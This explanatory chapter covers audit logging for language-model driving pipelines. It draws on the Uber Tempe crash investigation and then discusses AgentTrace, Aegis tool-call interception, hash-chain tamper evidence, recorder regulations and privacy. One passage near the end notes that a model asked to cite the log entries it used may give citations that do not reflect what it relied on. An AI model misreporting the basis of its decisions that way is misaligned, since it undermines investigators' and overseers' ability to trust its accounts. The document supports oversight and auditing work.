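The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before it. The car travelled about 85 metres in those 4.4 seconds.

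The changing classifications caused much of this delay. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its type and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the history. That left it with a single position, and it needed at least two to calculate speed and direction, so it could not detect that the object was moving towards the car's lane. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

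Another design choice delayed the braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking force very abruptly, the system held off braking for one second. During that second it checked the hazard again and left time for the operator to take over, but did not alert her. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, it still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the design called only for an alarm and a gradual slowdown.

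The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. Investigators can use the log to explain how the software behaved, but not to determine how much each party contributed to the death.

### The entries that explained the crash

Investigators could trace the delay because the car had saved its intermediate outputs with timestamps: each classification and the sensor behind it, each predicted path, and each plan. The woman first appears in the video from both forward-facing cameras about two seconds before impact, so someone with only the video might have wrongly concluded that the car had just two seconds to react.

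The speed record would have been misleading too. The car slowed from 72 to 65 km/h before the alarm because the system had planned, 3.6 seconds before impact, to prepare for a right turn at the next junction. Someone who saw only the speed record could have wrongly concluded that the car was slowing for the pedestrian.

The logs also helped investigators check the operator's explanation. She told them she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

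Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel. A log therefore needs to record both when the planner sends a braking command and when the brakes carry it out.

Most of this evidence came from Uber. NTSB compared it with data from Volvo's own control modules, which kept only 8 to 15 seconds around the impact, and the two agreed about the car's motion. Nothing comparable existed for the classifications, because Uber's system had switched off Volvo's driver-assistance functions and their recorder was empty. If Uber had altered the classifications, Volvo's data would not have revealed it. (Nothing in the report suggests that Uber did so.)

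NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, identifies the software on the car as version 2018.071.3p1. Uber later ran the saved sensor data through its September 2018 version. Uber reported that the newer software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The log has to record the software version because different versions can make different decisions from the same sensor data.

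### What a language-model pipeline has to save

In a language-model pipeline, the classification and the predicted path would be tool results, and the log would need to include several other inputs as well. The following list is an inference from the Tempe case and the systems in earlier sections, and no regulator has issued it.

| What to save | What an investigator could not tell without it |
|---|---|
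| References to the exact camera and lidar frames | Whether the cyclist was visible at all |
| The full prompt, including anything retrieved from memory | Whether a past drive supplied the path |
| Versions of the model, the tools and the fixed instructions | Whether a rerun tests the same planner |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and exact result | Whether the model invented or misread a result |
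| Every message, with its sender and the times of sending and arrival | Whether a warning was late or the model ignored it |
| Random seeds and the temperature setting | Whether a different answer in a rerun is due to chance |
| Every check that raised an alarm or changed the plan | Whether the reasoning describes the path that the car drove |
| The command sent and the time the car carried it out | Whether the car did what the planner ordered |

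Some of these items also appear in general lists for other machines. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, ask for traceable tool use, versioned policies and logs that reveal tampering. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, list random output as an obstacle to auditing. A saved random seed helps reproduce an output only if the rest of the setup is the same, including the hardware and the software that runs the model.

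The log should also include rejected plans. Suppose the model first proposes to pass the truck on the left, the collision checker reports a conflict, and the model then changes its plan to waiting. A log with only the final plan would make it look as if the model had detected the danger without the checker.

The log should also record skipped steps. A driving model such as Alpamayo 2 Edge writes reasoning only when needed, so an empty reasoning field could mean that the model wrote nothing or that the logger failed. An entry such as "no reasoning generated" distinguishes the two cases.

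Messages between cars are harder to trace, because each car's log holds only half of the exchange. Within one car, the software that coordinates the agents can label all the log entries for a decision with the same number. When the cars come from different manufacturers, no single company controls both logs, and nobody can tell whether a warning came in time unless the cars' clocks agree.

### A sample record and its size

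This is what one decision in the truck scene might look like in such a log. All the names and values are invented.

```
decision         4217, started 14:03:07.200
car state        30 km/h, goal: straight on
sensor frames    front camera 88120, lidar 44060
model            planner 3.2.1, temperature 0.2, seed 51877
prompt           file 4217 (saved in full)
message          from car B, sent 14:03:06.900, arrived 14:03:07.050
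                 "Cyclist crossing at the stopped truck"
tool call 1      detect_objects(range = 40 m), version 5.0
result 1         truck, 25 m, confidence 0.98
                 cyclist, 33 m, confidence 0.40
tool call 2      check_collision(path = "pass on the left"), version 2.4
result 2         conflict with cyclist at 4 s
reasoning        "Passing would cross the cyclist's path. Slow down and wait."
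meta-action      decelerate
trajectory       8, 14, 18 m along the lane after 1, 2, 3 s
checks           final path: no collision, path unchanged
command          brake at 2 m/s2, sent 14:03:07.940
carried out      14:03:07.990
previous hash    71d0...
hash             e83b...
```

An investigator can get several answers from this record without running anything. The message arrived 0.15 seconds before the decision started, so it could have been part of the prompt, and the saved prompt would show whether it was. The detector did find the cyclist, though with low confidence. The model considered passing and received a correct warning about it. (The last two lines help to reveal tampering.)

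A rough estimate of the storage needs some assumptions. Suppose that the car makes two decisions per second and that a record with its full prompt takes up 20 KB. Then

2 × 3,600 × 20 KB = 144 MB per hour

The images need far more space. With six cameras, ten images per second from each, and 43.1 KB per image (the size of a compressed camera image in LangCoop), the total is

6 × 10 × 3,600 × 43.1 KB ≈ 9.3 GB per hour

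or about 65 times as much as the text. Lidar data would add to this. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would produce about 1.4 TB of text and 93 TB of images every day. These figures are only illustrative, and a pipeline with longer prompts or better images could easily need several times as much.

A developer could therefore keep the text of every trip but might keep images only from around a crash or an alarm. An 8-second window would have covered the first detection in Tempe, but it would miss the images an agent used to write a description 20 seconds earlier, even if later agents still relied on that description. A past drive retrieved from memory may be months old, so the log has to include the retrieved text or a reference to a copy that nobody can change.

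### AgentTrace: connecting the entries

A log of this kind soon contains thousands of entries from components that run at the same time. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, propose a common format for language-model agents in general. They describe logging as a function

*L*(*S* : *E* : *C*) → *R*

which turns an event with content *E* and metadata *C* into a structured record *R*. *S* is one of three "surfaces", or kinds of activity. The driving examples here are invented.

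| Surface | Content | Example in the truck scene |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Calls to the agent's own functions, with their duration and any errors | The path planner started at 07.200 and finished at 07.930 |
| Cognitive | Prompts, answers and reasoning text | "Slow down and wait." |
| Contextual | Exchanges with outside systems, such as databases and web services | A request to a map server and its reply |

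Every record has the same outer fields: an identifier, the surface, the exact time, a trace number and a span number. A span is one operation with a beginning and an end. All the records of one run share a trace number, and the span of a database request lies inside the span of the step that made it. If each decision had its own trace number, an investigator could retrieve every record of the decision at the truck, even if four agents were writing to the log at once.

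AgentTrace wraps the agent's functions automatically, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. The wrapper writes one entry when a function starts and another when it finishes or fails. A start entry with no second entry shows which operation was still running when the log ended.

Parts of the format would have to be stricter for driving. AgentTrace saves summaries of a function's arguments and results, and a summary such as "returned 2 objects" would leave out the 0.4 confidence assigned to the cyclist. AgentTrace also never lets a logging failure stop the agent. That is sensible in a moving car too, but the log then needs an entry that marks the gap. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the logging overhead as low, but they report no measurements of it and no experiments on whether these logs help investigators find faults faster.

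### Writing the record before the action

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and work back to what the log must contain. They write the verdict as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

where *s* is the action, *c* is the context in which it happened, *ν* is whether it complied with a rule, *r* is who or what was responsible, and *σ* is the protection of the record against changes. If the log can't supply one of the five, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

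They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many other entries it has. For example, a rule might let the car pass a stopped vehicle only after a collision check on the same path. If the log records the time of every check but not the path it examined, nobody can tell whether the car obeyed, because it may have checked the left lane and driven somewhere else. Developers therefore have to know the rules before they design the log, because they can't add a field after the crash.

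Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a program that sits between a language model and its tools, to show that good records are practical. Aegis intercepts each tool call the model requests, scans the arguments for signs of danger and compares them with a set of rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human to approve. It records the decision along with the tool's name, the full arguments, the time and the output.

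Recording each call before sending the command has two advantages over logging only completed actions. A blocked call still leaves a record, even though nothing happened. And if a crash cuts the power, the record can survive, provided that the system has already written it to permanent storage. The system can record the output only after the call, so each call needs one entry before it and another after it.

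Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive interceptions. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. The calls came from ordinary software agents, not a car. The 500 harmless calls in the evaluation included database queries, file reads and web requests, and Aegis wrongly flagged six of them (1.2%). It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set.

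At 30 km/h, a car travels about 7 centimetres in 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay hardly matters for a single call. Ten calls in a row would add 83 milliseconds, most of the 100 milliseconds available to a planner that updates ten times per second. A wrongly blocked call is a more serious problem, because a car approaching a truck can't wait for someone to approve its collision check the way an office agent can wait for approval of a database query. A driving version would probably have to record most calls without blocking them and leave blocking to fast, fixed rules.

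Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't fully audited any single system. Aegis also records which agent made a call more reliably than it records which agent requested it. In a car with several agents, an investigator would therefore lack some of the information needed to find the agent responsible.

Saving the sender with every message is much easier than trying to work out afterwards which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the right key can identify which agent wrote it. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent. When the researchers removed all identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%.

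### How chained hashes reveal tampering

In Tempe, investigators had to rely on Uber's copy of the classifications. A hash chain makes it harder for a company to change such a log unnoticed. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, any change to the data gives a different one, and finding other data with the same code is practically impossible. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, gives a typical construction. For entry *i*, the hash is

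*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁*, *i*, *entryᵢ*)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and *hᵢ₋₁* is the hash of the entry before. Suppose someone changes the cyclist's confidence in entry 2 from 0.40 to 0.04. The content of entry 2 no longer gives *h₂*. If the person replaces *h₂* as well, entry 3 no longer fits, because its own hash depends on the old *h₂*. They would have to recalculate every later hash.

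Someone with access to the whole log could rewrite it. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends regularly copying the latest hash to an outside store that only accepts additions, because a rewritten log won't match the copied hash.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed hash chain. The chain detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but not the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should have been. Those entries matter most after a crash. In Tempe, deleting the last 1.5 seconds would have removed the record of the emergency, the delayed braking and the alarm.

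| Change to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain with copies of the latest hash stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Editing one entry | Caught | Caught |
| Deleting an entry from the middle | Caught | Caught |
| Deleting the last entries | Not caught | Caught for entries up to the last copy |
| Editing an entry and recalculating all later hashes | Not caught | Caught for entries up to the last copy |
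| Recording a false value in the first place | Not caught | Not caught |

A car that sent its latest hash to an outside store every second would leave at most about a second of entries unprotected, as long as it had a connection. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes would total only about 115 KB per hour.

The logging system can also add a digital signature to each entry using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of four levels, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and logs with no protection. Signatures make it harder to recalculate a chain, except for a carmaker that holds the key. An outside copy also protects against tampering by the carmaker.

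In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks for a request with one tool call, including the signatures, took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. That is roughly a fiftieth of the delay that Aegis added, but the Aegis measurement also includes sending the request to a separate program, classifying it and applying the rules.

The last row of the table matters most when a company presents its log as tamper-proof. If the detector misses the cyclist, a tamper-proof log will still preserve the false result "lane clear", and an investigator will need the sensor frames to discover the error.

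### What a complete log leaves open

The sample record doesn't show why the model chose to decelerate, even if every entry is genuine and correct. The collision checker reported a conflict, another car sent a warning, and a truck was standing 25 metres ahead. Any one of these could have been enough, and the model might also have slowed because most human drivers in its training data did so in similar places.

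This was less of a problem with the Tempe log. Once investigators knew the rule that a new classification erases the tracking history, they could follow each step from the classification to the predicted path. A language model has no such rule to look up. Its weights determine its output, but nobody can read them as a list of reasons.

Reasoning text in the log doesn't close this gap. AlSayyad and colleagues want their records to be faithful to an agent's internal and external behaviour. Their cognitive surface saves what the model wrote, but even an exact copy of ORION's text would be poor evidence of why ORION braked.

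The links between entries are similarly limited because, as Nian and colleagues note, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. In AgentTrace, for example, a tool call inside a planning step shows that the step made the call, but not whether a different result would have changed the plan. If the model is asked to cite the entries it used, its citations may not reflect what it relied on, as shown by the citations that Chen and colleagues rewarded in training.

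A complete log makes the necessary tests possible. If it includes the prompt, the versions and the settings, an investigator could edit the collision checker's result and rerun the planner. If the prompt were missing, they would have to guess what the model had received, and the result would apply to that guess rather than to the planner's original decision.

### What recording rules ask for in late 2026

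UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Its entries can be very short. According to *UN R157* (2023), on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, one provision requires an "occurrence flag" when the system aborts a lane change. In the truck scene, the flag could show that the car gave up a move to the left, but it would not contain the collision checker's result, the oncoming car's message or the model's reasoning.

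This fits the recorder's purpose. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group described the recorder's primary objective as monitoring overall safety and identifying when the automated system is in control. In another session, delegates agreed that investigators could use the data for liability questions but that this was not the primary goal. A recorder built only for these purposes would have shown in Tempe that the automated system was driving until just before the impact, but it would not have needed to record the changing classifications.

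A newer set of UN rules covers automated driving systems more broadly. It has two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because countries join UN vehicle rules under two agreements. The recorder provisions are based on guidance that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum endorsed in June 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The working group then moved the guidance into annexes of the new rules, leaving two items to settle before meetings in June 2026.

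Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, advised the British government on which data these recorders should keep for monitoring safety performance and investigating incidents. Investigators need more detail than a record of who was in control, but that doesn't necessarily mean manufacturers must save tool calls, reasoning text or messages between agents. A regulator that treats the automated system as one unit could require a record of what the system detected and did, and leave the steps in between to the manufacturer.

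The EU's AI Act seems more relevant because its Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. For type-approved vehicles, however, the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves most of its high-risk requirements, including Article 12, to the separate laws on vehicle approval. Lawmakers must take those requirements into account when they write further vehicle rules, so Article 12 could affect cars indirectly. It doesn't expressly list tool calls, reasoning text or agent messages. An EU vehicle regulation states the intention to make UN Regulation 157 compulsory for approving automated driving systems.

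China has a mandatory standard for recorders in automated vehicles, GB 44497. Since 2021, the US federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Reporting a crash is a separate duty from keeping a log, and a company can hand over the tool calls and messages behind a crash only if its system saved them.

For now, investigators shouldn't assume that a car with an approved recorder has also kept a trace of its language model. The two records may come from separate systems with different clocks, owners and retention periods. If the approved recorder stored the number of the current decision and the latest hash of the trace, investigators could match the two records, and a carmaker could not replace the trace after a crash without detection.

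### Retention and privacy

A detailed driving log contains personal data about people who never agreed to provide it. Camera frames show pedestrians and number plates, position data reveal where passengers live, and a prompt may include whatever a passenger said to the car. Messages also record the movements of other drivers. The log is attractive to thieves because it holds all of this in one place.

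Older crash recorders avoid much of the problem by recording less. A UN regulation on event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, excludes from its scope the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. A log of messages between cars can't leave out as much, because it needs a shared clock time to show whether the warning about the cyclist arrived before the decision, and a position to compare the cyclist's reported location with the road.

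Nian and colleagues acknowledge that a full audit record can conflict with the principle of collecting as little personal data as possible. They list selective recording, redaction and encryption among the possible remedies, but say they haven't established which remedies keep enough detail for an audit. Blurring faces, for example, protects pedestrians' privacy, but a detector may respond differently to a blurred image, so a rerun might not reproduce the original result.

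Deleting an old entry also breaks a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that deletes only the entry's sensitive content. The system stores this content in encrypted form and calculates the chain from hashes of the content, so the chain stays intact when the content is erased. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a note recording the erasure.

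With this method, someone could recover a short message from its hash even after the text is erased. If the text was "hold" or "go", as in CoopReflect, anyone could hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a random value to the message before hashing, and erasing that value along with the message, would prevent this.

The retention period is a compromise. If the carmaker erases content after 30 days and a cyclist files a claim after 60, the remaining entries could still show that a message arrived at 14:03:07.050 and that the car then braked, but not what the message was about.
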